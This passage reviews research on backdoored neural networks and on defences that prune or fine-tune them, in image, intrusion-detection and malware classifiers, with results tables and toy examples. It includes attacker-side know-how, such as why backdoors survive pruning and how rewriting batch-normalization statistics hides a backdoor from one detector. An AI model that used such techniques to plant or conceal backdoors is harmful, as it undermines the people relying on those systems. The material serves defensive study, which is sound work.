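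The preparation had only small drawbacks for the attacker. Before any defence, attack success stayed about the same on faces and speech and fell from 99.1% to 89.9% on signs. Liu and colleagues describe clean accuracy as unchanged, although their figures show it 2.9 points lower on signs.

They conclude that a backdoor does not need units of its own, and suggest two ways clean and triggered inputs could share units. The trigger could suppress units that clean inputs normally activate, or it could make a shared unit fire more strongly than clean inputs do, since a ReLU output has no upper limit.

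In a modified version of the invented digit network, a backdoor could depend on how strongly a unit responds. Suppose a unit outputs 2 on a clean image of a 3 and 10 on the same image with the trigger, and feeds the score for "7" with a weight of 2. If the rest of the network contributes −2 to the score for "7" and 9 to the score for "3", the clean image scores 2 for "7" and the network classifies it as a 3. The trigger raises the score for "7" to 18, so the network classifies the image as a 7. No unit in this example is silent on clean data. Deleting the unit would stop the attack but also lower the score for "7" on clean images, so the network might start to misclassify real 7s.

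Fine-pruning still worked fairly well on the prepared networks:

| Prepared network | Measure | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Clean accuracy | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Faces | Attack success | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Speech | Attack success | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Street signs | Clean accuracy | 82.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% |
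| Street signs | Attack success | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Liu and colleagues explain this with the same argument about gradients. Clean inputs activate the shared units, so fine-tuning on clean data changes those units and disrupts the trigger response. The sign network fits this explanation well. Fine-tuning alone left 92.1% attack success when the backdoor had its own units, but only 41.9% when it used shared units. The speech network does not fit, because fine-tuning alone worked slightly worse against the shared backdoor, leaving 52.0% attack success compared with 43.5% when the backdoor had its own units.

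Another odd result is that fine-pruning removed the prepared speech backdoor completely, while fine-tuning alone left more than half of it. If pruning had deleted only decoys, which play no part in the network's answers, the two defences should have given similar results. Pruning may have gone further than the decoys, because the customer stops only when clean accuracy falls, and by then some of the shared units are gone too. Fine-tuning would then have to rebuild part of the network's ordinary behaviour from clean examples, which don't contain the trigger.

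Liu and colleagues compare the defences by subtracting attack success from clean accuracy. On speech, fine-pruning scores 0.968 against the ordinary attack and 0.986 against the prepared one, while fine-tuning scores 0.555 and 0.468. They conclude that the customer should always fine-prune. This follows from the speech and sign results, but the two defences score almost the same on faces.

Liu and colleagues don't claim that fine-pruning will always work. Fine-tuning trains the network only to answer correctly on clean data, so any loss of the backdoor is a side effect. An attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning keeps the backdoor, and the researchers had no proof that such weights don't exist. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but fine-tuning would then amount to training the network from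 scratch.

### Fine-pruning in tests from 2025 and 2026

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that fine-pruning is one of the three defences researchers most often compare their own with. They also found that researchers had tested only about 58% of the proposed defences against an attacker who adapts to them. Fine-pruning's original study included such a test. In the review's own experiments with other defences, performance depended heavily on the dataset and type of network. A good result on three networks from 2018 is therefore a weak basis for predicting how fine-pruning will do elsewhere.

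In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) reran part of *BackdoorBench* on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They counted a backdoor as removed if attack success fell to 5% or less. With a BadNets-style trigger, the simplest kind, and 10% of the training images poisoned, fine-pruning removed the backdoor in all 11 runs. Fine-tuning alone did too, so these runs provide no evidence that pruning was necessary.

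Against four other attacks, the same defences (fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related retraining method called NAD) removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 runs. Each method was tested on 23 backdoored networks, so fine-pruning succeeded at most once. Wu and colleagues classify the triggers in all four attacks as global because they spread over the whole image, whereas a BadNets trigger occupies one small area. A global trigger may be more likely to rely on filters that ordinary images also use, but these results don't show which units carried the backdoors.

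Even against the BadNets trigger, success depended on details of the attacker's training that a customer would not normally know. In the 11 successful runs, the attacker's training had gradually lowered the learning rate. When Xu and colleagues changed one setting to keep the rate constant, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the backdoor in 15 of 33 runs, down from 33 of 33. In separate experiments with a slightly different network and 5% of the images poisoned, fine-tuning alone succeeded in 1 of 8 runs. Such differences might also explain why fine-tuning removed one of the three backdoors in 2018 and left another almost untouched.

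Xu and colleagues also question the usual way of measuring how much a defence harms a network, which is to compare a backdoored network's clean accuracy before and after treatment. Poisoning can lower accuracy before any defence is applied, and fine-tuning may recover some of that loss, which hides harm from the defence. They therefore also applied each defence to a nearly identical network without a backdoor. They report that fine-pruning raised the clean accuracy of the BadNets networks by about 0.2 points but lowered that of the networks without a backdoor by 1.05 points.

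The same effect could have made fine-pruning look better than it was in 2018, especially on signs, where clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.3%. Liu and colleagues did not report applying their defences to networks without a backdoor. This matters to a customer who fine-prunes every network they receive as a precaution, since most of those networks may have no backdoor. The loss of accuracy also depends on how much clean data the customer has. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments on networks without a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when they used 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when they used all of it.

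For street signs, there is a closer comparison. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tested three modern object detectors on traffic signs and on everyday objects. Some of the backdoors made the detector mislabel an object and others made it overlook the object. With 100 clean images of signs or 500 of everyday objects to work with, the median attack success rates were:

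| Defence | Traffic signs | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 87.0% | 96.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 72.2% | 94.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 74.7% | 94.7% |

Pruning before fine-tuning did not improve results on either dataset, and pruning more did not help. Attack success for the mislabelling backdoors fell below 50% only after Dunnett and colleagues pruned more than 50% to 70% of the network, depending on the detector. By then the detectors also performed badly on clean images and were no better at recognising triggered objects. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that the attack failed only because the detector had stopped working. For backdoors that hide an object, pruning increased attack success, presumably because a damaged detector misses more objects anyway.

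This is a much worse result than the fall from 99.1% to 28.8% in the 2018 sign detector, but Dunnett and colleagues used newer detectors, different attacks and a different measure of success. In some of their attacks, the attacker also altered the training procedure. Their results don't show whether the trigger's units were active on clean images or whether the backdoors survived the deletions for some other reason.

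Fine-pruning has also had mixed results outside image recognition. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tests it on a backdoored model that generates molecules. Pruning the least active 20% of the model's neurons and then fine-tuning lowered attack success from 100% to 67% and left the share of valid molecules at 97%. With 30% pruned, attack success was still 54%, and the share of valid molecules had fallen to 86%.

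*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a pruning test on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Much as Liu and colleagues had done, the researchers pruned the least active neurons first and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points, but they did not fine-tune afterwards. Attack success did not change in three of the combinations of dataset and network, and fell by at most 28 points in the others. The researchers had not designed their attack, which leaves the poisoned examples correctly labelled, to evade pruning. They think pruning failed because the trigger uses neurons that also process clean inputs.

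## Intrusion and malware detectors where silence is a poor guide

An intrusion detector sorts network traffic into normal and malicious. A company may buy one already trained, and a dishonest supplier could include a backdoor that lets certain attacks through. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), Bachl, Hartl and colleagues planted such backdoors to test whether defences developed for image networks would remove them. Pruning never removed the backdoor in their neural network, even though they had done nothing to protect it.

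### A trigger in a packet counter

Bachl and colleagues used two public network traffic datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017, each with more than two million flows. A flow is a series of packets exchanged between two computers. The detector receives only summary figures for each flow, such as its duration, packet count and average packet length.

The trigger uses the time-to-live (TTL), a number in each packet that routers count down so that misdirected packets do not circulate forever. Packets in the same flow nearly always have the same TTL; it varied within only 7 flows of UNSW-NB15 and 965 of CIC-IDS-2017. The attacker changes the TTL of a malicious flow's first packet by one, which raises the standard deviation of the flow's TTL slightly above zero. The detector learns from the poisoned training data to treat such flows as normal.

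The neural network has five fully connected layers of 512 ReLU neurons. It classified 98.9% of flows correctly on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on CIC-IDS-2017, and the trigger worked at least 99.8% of the time on both datasets.

### Three ways of pruning

Like Liu and colleagues, they pruned the neurons that were least active on clean data first. They tried this on all layers together, the last layer alone and the first layer alone. None of these variants removed the backdoor, and pruning too many neurons reduced clean accuracy.

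They then tested three possible reasons. The first was the use of averages, so they ranked the neurons by how often each one fired instead. The second was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons and so discourages a network from relying on just a few. The third was that the data contain far fewer malicious flows than normal ones, so they reversed the backdoor to make the trigger cause normal flows to look malicious. The backdoor survived pruning in every case. The reversed version also guards against a measurement problem, because a detector damaged by pruning may call everything normal, which would count as a success for the original attack but not for the reversed one.

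Bachl and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with the presence of the trigger. The correlation should be near 1 for a neuron devoted to the trigger and near 0 for one unaffected by it. If pruning worked as intended, it would delete the highly correlated neurons first. On CIC-IDS-2017, pruning did not follow this order, and many correlations lay between 0 and 1. They conclude that most neurons serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification.

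Intermediate correlations alone do not prove this. A neuron could be silent on clean flows and output 1 on half of the triggered ones. If half the flows in the test are triggered, its correlation would be about 0.58, even though it contributes nothing on clean flows. But pruning would delete such a neuron early, so the failure of pruning strengthens the conclusion.

### Why fine-tuning may have failed too

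Fine-tuning on clean flows eventually weakened the backdoor slightly, but it took more computation than training a new detector from scratch. This is surprising if most neurons serve both normal detection and the backdoor, because fine-tuning can correct neurons that clean flows activate.

One possible explanation, which Bachl and colleagues do not discuss, is that the trigger response depends on particular weights of neurons that are otherwise busy with ordinary traffic. Suppose a first-layer neuron outputs max(0, d + 50s), where d combines ordinary features and s is the standard deviation of the TTL. On a clean flow with d = 2 and s = 0, it outputs 2. If the trigger raises s to 0.2, which is about right for a flow of 25 packets, it outputs 12. Pruning by clean activity would spare this neuron. The gradient for the weight of 50 is (∂L/∂a) · r · s, which is zero on every clean flow because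 s is zero. Fine-tuning would therefore correct the neuron's other weights but not the one that responds to the trigger. (The real detector rescales its inputs, so s would be nearly constant on clean flows but not exactly zero.)

The results for fine-pruning fit this explanation. Bachl and colleagues tried many pruning strategies, each followed by fine-tuning. After one pass through the data, only pruning part of the first layer had noticeably weakened the backdoor, mainly on CIC-IDS-2017. The first layer takes in the TTL figures. The researchers suggest that this layer matters because the trigger is so simple, and they doubt that pruning it would work in general.

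### Removing unused leaves from a random forest

Silence on clean traffic was a better guide to the backdoor when the detector was a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, trained on the same traffic with the same trigger. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to a flow until the flow reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives a verdict. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves that clean flows reached least often. In their most elaborate version, they removed only leaves with the verdict "normal" and, among equally used leaves, began with those that took the fewest tests to reach.

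On UNSW-NB15, removing leaves reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero. Accuracy on ordinary traffic was still well above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone, and the method worked even with 1% of the clean validation data. On CIC-IDS-2017, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary flows there whose TTL also varies, which make triggered flows harder to separate from clean ones.

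A flow reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so the trigger can change a tree's output only by sending the flow to a different leaf. If clean flows rarely have a varying TTL, they may never reach that leaf. A neural network can classify clean and triggered flows differently while using the same neurons for both, so the trigger and the traffic cannot fully explain why pruning failed on the network.

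### Tracing active paths from the input

An auditor can examine input features instead of neurons. Bachl and colleagues set the standard deviation of the TTL to one value after another across a whole dataset and plotted the neural network's average verdict for each value. The plot dropped sharply towards "normal" at certain low values, which a network engineer would not expect. But a similar plot showed that the detector also relied on the average TTL, because normal and malicious flows happened to have different TTLs in the data, so an odd dependence on one feature does not prove an attack.

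Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, start from features and then cut weights. For any single input, a ReLU network behaves like a linear formula, because each neuron is either off or passes on its weighted sum. The contribution of feature j to the verdict on input i is therefore

φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼxᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the feature's value and βᵢⱼ is its slope in that formula. An active path is a chain of weights that leads from a feature to the output through neurons that are switched on. The method has three steps:

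1. Calculate the contributions for a dataset that includes some triggered flows, and group flows with similar contributions.
2. Find the features whose average contributions differ most between the largest group and the others, and have an analyst inspect them.
3. Delete weights between the suspicious features and the first hidden layer if they lie on paths that the suspicious group often uses.

Høyheim and colleagues tested this on a detector with 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. They planted a trigger in 1% of the flows by setting the highest TTL in the flow to 66, whereas it was between 62 and 64 in the original data. The analysis separated out a group of 3,233 flows that all had the value 66.

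Before the repair, the detector caught 5.19% of triggered malicious flows. Afterwards it caught 90.91%, the same share as for malicious flows without the trigger. A second trigger also set the lowest TTL to 61. The repair raised detection of malicious flows with this trigger from 0% to 90.48%, and detection of those without it stayed at 90.91%.

This method does not require any neuron to be silent on clean data, but it needs data that contain the trigger, which a customer who receives only a finished network may not have. Høyheim and colleagues tested it on a single dataset, with backdoors they planted themselves, and did not compare it with other defences. They also don't report what happens if the customer removes the TTL features and retrains, which would be a useful comparison because Bachl and colleagues recommend leaving out features that a detector doesn't need.

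### Looking for shifted activations in malware classifiers

In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) propose a defence for malware classifiers, which examine programs instead of traffic. It is based on how a neuron's activations shift when the trigger appears, whether or not the neuron is silent without it. They first used a known trigger to find the 20% of neurons in each layer that mattered most to a backdoor. Adding the trigger to malware shifted these neurons' activations substantially, and the shift grew from layer to layer. A classifier without the backdoor showed no substantial shift.

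A customer cannot measure this shift without the trigger, so PBP uses statistics stored in the network. Batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations, keep a running mean and variance from training. If the training data were poisoned, these figures partly reflect the poisoned examples. PBP uses them as follows:

1. Train a new network on a small clean dataset to classify programs correctly while matching the old network's activation statistics. Mark the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients as suspects.
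2. Add random noise to the old network's weights.
3. Fine-tune the old network on clean data, but in alternate rounds reverse the updates to the suspects, so that training pushes them away from their present role.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on EMBER, a collection of 1.1 million Windows programs, and on 149,534 Android apps from the AndroZoo collection. The EMBER trigger makes any malware look harmless, while the AndroZoo trigger does this for only one malware family. They fine-tuned on clean data amounting to a tenth of the training set.

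| Data and share poisoned | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After PBP | Clean accuracy before | After PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| EMBER, 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 17.6% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| AndroZoo, 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| AndroZoo, 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| AndroZoo, 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

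PBP clearly did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the EMBER figures don't measure backdoor removal alone. The attacker built the EMBER trigger from feature values that already suggest harmless software, and even a classifier without a backdoor classified 70% of the triggered malware as harmless. Removing only the backdoor would therefore have left attack success near 70%. PBP reduced it to about 18%, so it must also have made the classifier more likely to flag programs as malware in general. Nguyen and colleagues do report that the treated classifier flags more harmless programs.

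Accuracy fell more when less clean data was available. On AndroZoo with 0.5% of the data poisoned, fine-tuning on clean data equal to 1% of the training set reduced attack success to 2.9%, but also reduced clean accuracy to 91.3%. Labeling every app harmless would give about 90% accuracy, because most of the apps are harmless.

Nguyen and colleagues compared PBP only with five kinds of fine-tuning. They did not try pruning the least active neurons, and they did not report how many of the backdoor's neurons were silent on clean programs. Their results show that a defence can work without looking for silent neurons, but not that pruning would have failed on these classifiers.

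### Possible reasons for the failures

Liu and colleagues suggested that backdoors use a network's spare capacity. A small detector might have none, which would force the backdoor to share neurons with the ordinary task. Neither intrusion study tested this by pruning networks of different sizes. Nguyen and colleagues did vary the size of their networks, from 22 million to 120 million weights, but only to test PBP. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves, for a formal model of poisoning, that a backdoor attack cannot succeed if there is no capacity to memorize anything beyond the ordinary task. So a detector that has learned a backdoor presumably had some spare capacity, but the theorem does not establish whether the backdoor uses separate neurons.

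Bachl and colleagues suggest that pruning and fine-tuning may not suit fully connected networks, although they see no obvious reason why. But clean inputs and backdoors can share neurons in convolutional networks too. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) retrained the face network with the sunglasses trigger using different training settings, and found that clean faces then activated the backdoor's neurons as well. Fine-pruning left attack success at 96%. They had searched for settings that would break the defence, but had not changed the attack itself to evade pruning. Pruning also largely failed on the spiking networks in *Temporal Poisoning*, some of which were convolutional. The two largest reductions in attack success there varied widely between training runs.

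Another proposal is that triggers made of ordinary feature values produce ordinary activations. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter and colleagues (2023) suggest this to explain why a different defence, which looks for unusual activations, did poorly at separating some poisoned examples from clean ones. They did not test the idea by pruning networks backdoored with ordinary trigger values and networks backdoored with unusual ones.

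Pleiter and colleagues pruned a network that predicts forest type from a table of measurements and had a backdoor triggered by a single feature. Clean accuracy began to fall at once, but attack success fell only after they had pruned about 20% of the neurons in the layers they targeted. To remove the backdoor, they had to prune half of the neurons in those layers, which cut clean accuracy from 95.4% to 70.2%. Fine-tuning then restored accuracy to 92.1%, with attack success at 4.2%. The defence worked only because they could measure attack success and knew how far to prune. They think the backdoor shared neurons with ordinary classification, but they did not measure the overlap directly.

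Bachl and colleagues tested only one of these explanations, unbalanced classes, and reversing the backdoor did not make pruning work. The malware results also suggest that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning without imbalance, since EMBER's training set has equal numbers of harmless and malicious programs. The balance of the clean data used for repair can still matter. When Nguyen and colleagues used PBP to repair an AndroZoo classifier, attack success was still 49% with one malicious app per hundred harmless ones in the repair data, but fell to 0.1% with four per hundred.

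## Measuring every filter in an image classifier

Researchers can measure how far a backdoor shares units with the ordinary task by deleting the units one at a time and checking whether each deletion harms the task, the backdoor or both. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) and *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (Li, Yu and Yi, 2024), both from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, report this test on backdoored copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier that is a standard test network for backdoor defences. Both teams trained the copies on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the images so that the network would put triggered images in a class chosen by the attacker.

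### Deleting one filter at a time

The studies measure harm by the loss, the error figure that training tries to reduce. The clean loss compares the network's answers on clean images with the true labels. The backdoor loss compares its answers on triggered images with the attacker's label, so it is low when the attack works. If F is the full network and F₋ᵢ is the same network with filter i set to zero, then

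clean loss change = L_clean(F₋ᵢ) − L_clean(F)

backdoor loss change = L_backdoor(F₋ᵢ) − L_backdoor(F)

A positive change means that the filter was helping. Li, Jiang and Yi use the two numbers to sort filters into four kinds:

| Kind of filter | Clean loss after deletion | Backdoor loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Clean | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Hybrid | Rises | Rises |
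| Redundant | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

Unit A in the invented digit network is a backdoor unit. Deleting it leaves the clean loss unchanged. On the triggered image of a 3, deleting it lowers the score of the attacker's answer from 22 to 2, below the competing answer's 9, and raises the backdoor loss from almost 0 to about 7. Unit B is redundant because it can never fire.

A filter that is silent on all clean images has a clean loss change of zero, but a filter that fires on every clean image may also have a change of zero if other filters do the same job. The backdoor filters in the table are therefore only candidates for being clean-dormant.

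Deleting filters one at a time can also miss part of a backdoor. If the digit network had two copies of unit A, the triggered image would score 42 for "7", and deleting either copy would leave 22. The attack would still work, so both copies would count as redundant. Li, Yu and Yi acknowledge that the effect of deleting several filters together is hard to calculate from the effects of deleting each one.

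### Where the backdoor filters were

Li, Jiang and Yi plotted the filters of networks backdoored by six attacks. The triggers included a small patch (BadNets), a faint picture laid over the whole image (Blend), a slight warping of the image (WaNet) and a pattern that differs for each image (the input-aware attack). They found hybrid filters as well as backdoor filters, and concluded that one should not assume each filter serves only one task. Neither study gives the number of filters of each kind, so the share of backdoor filters that might be clean-dormant is unknown.

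The location of the backdoor filters depended on the attack. Li, Yu and Yi report that Blend and WaNet, whose triggers cover the whole image, put more backdoor filters in the early layers. For these two attacks they pruned throughout the network, but for most of the others they pruned only the last two of its four blocks. They also found that backdoor filters tend to connect most strongly to backdoor filters in the previous layer.

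Their most direct evidence about silent filters comes from the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network. Fine-pruning deleted 88 dormant filters there, and none was among the filters whose deletion would have raised the backdoor loss. These filters resembled unit B more than unit A. The result covers only one network, and Li, Yu and Yi don't say which attack it had, but it contradicts the idea that the quietest filters are the best place to look for a backdoor.

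The size of a filter's weights may be a better clue. Li, Jiang and Yi found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters with the same clean loss change. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, could explain this. If an honest training run contained unit B, nothing would counteract the shrinking, because B never fires and so gets no correction. Unit A fires on the poisoned images, and training on them would keep its weights large. Weight size might therefore separate two units that look identical on clean data, provided that the attacker used weight decay and did not alter the weights afterwards. However, Li, Jiang and Yi suggest that two advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, produce backdoor filters with smaller weights, which are hard to tell from redundant filters.

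### Why a backdoor might get units of its own

*Training with More Confidence* (2022) offers a geometric explanation. It describes a trigger by a mask m, which is 1 for the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern t, which gives the new values of those pixels. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

(1 − m)·x + m·t,

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. An ideal backdoor produces the attacker's answer on every image with this trigger, and no other trigger sets it off. For such a backdoor, the paper proves that the inputs that set it off are exactly those that satisfy

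Ax = b, with b = At,

where A is a matrix with the mask on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In the digit network, the triggered images are those in which all four corner pixels equal 1. Each corner pixel contributes one linear equation, so these images form a flat slice through the space of possible images. The paper calls this slice a hyperplane, although strictly that is true only for a one-pixel trigger. It argues that trained networks behave almost linearly, and that backdoor-related neurons, which respond strongly to triggered inputs, form this flat boundary. In an experiment with two-number inputs, the trigger set the second number to 0.6. As the poisoned share of the training data rose from 7.5% to 15%, the region where the network gave the attacker's answer came closer to the ideal straight line.

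The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of an ideal backdoor, and it doesn't determine how many neurons the network uses. Unit A can recognise its trigger alone only because the trigger's pixels have the highest permitted value. Suppose the trigger made all four pixels mid-grey (0.5). A weighted sum at mid-grey is the average of its values for four black pixels and four white ones, so any single unit that fired on the grey trigger would also fire on at least one of those patterns. The network would have to combine several units, and some of them might also help classify clean images. Triggers that warp the image or lay a faint picture over it don't fit the mask-and-pattern description. The argument makes dedicated units plausible for bright patches but doesn't establish that most backdoors have them.

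### Reconstructing the trigger

Most later defences look for signs other than silence. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to recover the trigger from the network and a small set of clean images:

1. For each class, search for the smallest mask and pattern that make the network put clean images in that class.
2. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, treat that change as the trigger.
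3. Add the reconstructed trigger to clean images and prune the units whose activations rise the most.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small compared with the changes needed to move inputs into other classes. In tests by Li, Jiang and Yi, it detected every network backdoored with a BadNets patch, but only 25.5% of those backdoored with WaNet, 20.5% with Blend and 9.5% with the input-aware attack.

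Pruning can work with an approximate trigger. Li, Yu and Yi used triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed from 500 clean images to guide a more elaborate search for filters to delete. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, deleting those filters reduced the average attack success rate to 1.3%, compared with 0.6% when they used the real triggers.

This test can detect a unit that is silent on clean images, because if the reconstructed trigger activates the unit, its output stands out against its clean output of zero. But the search for the trigger may miss such a unit. The search improves the mask and pattern by following gradients, and unit A contributes no gradient until the four corner pixels add up to more than 3. A search that starts below that value may settle on some other pattern that looks like a 7. Pruning the units that respond to that pattern would leave A in place.

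### Nudging the weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, set off backdoors without any trigger by making small changes to the network itself. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, so that its output became

a = max(0, (1 + δ)w·x + (1 + ξ)b),

and searched for the values of δ and ξ that most increased the error on clean images. For changes of the same size, backdoored networks made more errors than an honest one, and most of these errors were the attacker's chosen class. Wu and Wang's explanation is that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images but easy to wake.

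Their defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It then looks for the masks that minimise

0.2 × (clean loss) + 0.8 × (clean loss after the worst changes of up to 40%).

Adversarial Neuron Pruning starts each mask at 1, then alternates between finding damaging changes and adjusting the masks to limit the damage. It then deletes every neuron whose mask has fallen below 0.2. With 500 clean images, it reduced attack success to between 0.3% and 4.0% for six attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on average. For the Blend attack, it reduced attack success to 0.5%, compared with 65.4% for fine-pruning.

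This test can miss a silent neuron that is too far from firing. On the clean image with the brightest corner, unit A's weighted sum is 0.4 and its bias is −3. At best, changes of 40% increase the weighted sum and shrink the bias, giving 1.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.24, so A still outputs zero. Its mask gets no gradient and stays at 1, so the defence keeps the neuron. Making A fire would take changes of more than 76%, but Wu and Wang found that their method worked well with limits between 20% and 70%. Units in deeper layers are less protected, because the defence changes all the earlier layers at the same time, which alters the deeper units' inputs.

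Wu and Wang also pruned a four-layer digit classifier. Deleting two neurons in its convolutional second layer cut attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer cut attack success only to 4.4%, and clean accuracy fell to 92.5%. This somewhat supports Bachl and colleagues' suspicion that pruning works less well in fully connected layers.

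### Looking at values before the ReLU

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) examines each unit's values before the ReLU, because the ReLU hides the differences between silent units. Clean and triggered images produced nearly the same bell-shaped distribution in most units, but two distributions with clearly different averages in backdoor units.

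A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for this double shape without knowing which images are poisoned. Zheng and colleagues rescale each unit's values to the same variance and calculate their entropy, a measure of spread that is highest for a single bell curve. Unusually low entropy suggests that a unit is part of the backdoor.

A customer who has only the network and some clean images can use batch-normalization statistics, the stored averages on which PBP also relies. If the stored mean and standard deviation for a unit are μ̃ and σ̃, and the clean images give μ and σ, the mismatch is

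D = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²)/(2σ̃²) − 1/2.

D is zero when the two sets of figures agree. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues prune units whose D is more than three standard deviations above the average for their layer. After pruning with 500 clean images, seven attacks succeeded between 0.6% and 7.0% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Ten images were enough for some attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, a trigger that imitates reflections still worked 23.8% of the time.

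The test can detect a backdoored unit even if the unit stays silent on clean inputs. Suppose 10% of the training images contained the digit trigger, and the sum of the four corner pixels on clean images has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The trigger raises the sum to 4, so the stored mean is 0.58 and the stored standard deviation is about 1.14. This gives D ≈ 2 for unit A, far above the zero expected of an unaffected unit. The test detects the trigger's effect on a unit's inputs, not its output, so unit B, which adds up the same pixels, gets the same D even though it can never fire. Because B never fires, deleting it by mistake would do no harm.

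The method relies on the stored statistics still reflecting the poisoned data, which an attacker who supplies the finished network can easily prevent. Apart from a small constant, batch normalization computes γ(z − μ̃)/σ̃ + β, where γ and β are learned in training. The attacker can replace μ̃ and σ̃ with the clean values μ and σ, change γ to γσ/σ̃, and add γ(μ − μ̃)/σ̃ to β. The network then gives the same answers, but D is zero. Zheng and colleagues tested only attacks that poison the training data, where the attacker may never have access to the finished network.

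### Making the network forget its ordinary task

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, first damage a copy of the network and then find out which filters get in the way of repairing it. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the copy to increase its error on clean images until it does no better than guessing. It then tends to put every clean image in the attacker's class.
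2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each filter a mask between 0 and 1. Adjust only the masks to make the copy accurate on the same clean images again.
3. Delete from the original network the filters whose masks have fallen close to zero.

The repair has to be coarser than the damage. If it could change every weight, it would simply undo the first step. Because it can only turn whole filters down, it turns down those that now push clean images towards the attacker's class. (Li, Lyu and colleagues put it differently, saying that the repair reuses dormant backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features.)

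With 500 clean images, the method reduced average attack success over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left average attack success at 14.3%, and fine-pruning left it at 56.5%. Out of the 4,810 units that Wu and Wang count in a ResNet-18, the method deleted 28 for Blend, 41 for BadNets, and 155 for an attack that makes poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. These counts roughly indicate each backdoor's size. Li, Lyu and colleagues report that the method works less well when the attacker poisons 1% of the data or less, because the backdoor is then harder to separate from ordinary features.

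This method would also miss unit A. Training to increase the error uses the gradients of ordinary training with the sign reversed, and these are zero for a silent unit, so A's weights would not change in the first step and its mask would stay at 1 in the second. The method could detect a deeper unit if changes in earlier layers made that unit fire on clean images. The good results of this method and of Adversarial Neuron Pruning therefore suggest that many backdoor units in these networks fire at least a little on clean images, or start to after modest changes elsewhere.

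### Backdoors that return after fine-tuning

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured average activations in the last convolutional layer while a backdoored ResNet-18 unlearned its ordinary task. The units whose weights changed most tended to be those most involved in the backdoor. They responded more strongly to triggered images than to clean ones, but their clean activations also tended to be higher than those of other units, so fine-pruning would tend to spare them.

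Since these units also contribute to clean accuracy, Lin and colleagues set only some of the units' weights to zero. This kept clean accuracy between 81% and 83%, whereas removing whole units until attack success reached zero lowered it to between 70% and 76%, depending on the attack.

The network then needed fine-tuning to recover its accuracy, and this partly restored some of the backdoors:

| Attack | Attack success after removing weights | After ordinary fine-tuning | After modified fine-tuning |
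|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Blend | 0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 0% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Image-specific pattern | 0% | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning used only clean images and raised clean accuracy to about 91%. The modified version adds a penalty for large gradients, which is meant to stop the backdoor units from becoming active again.

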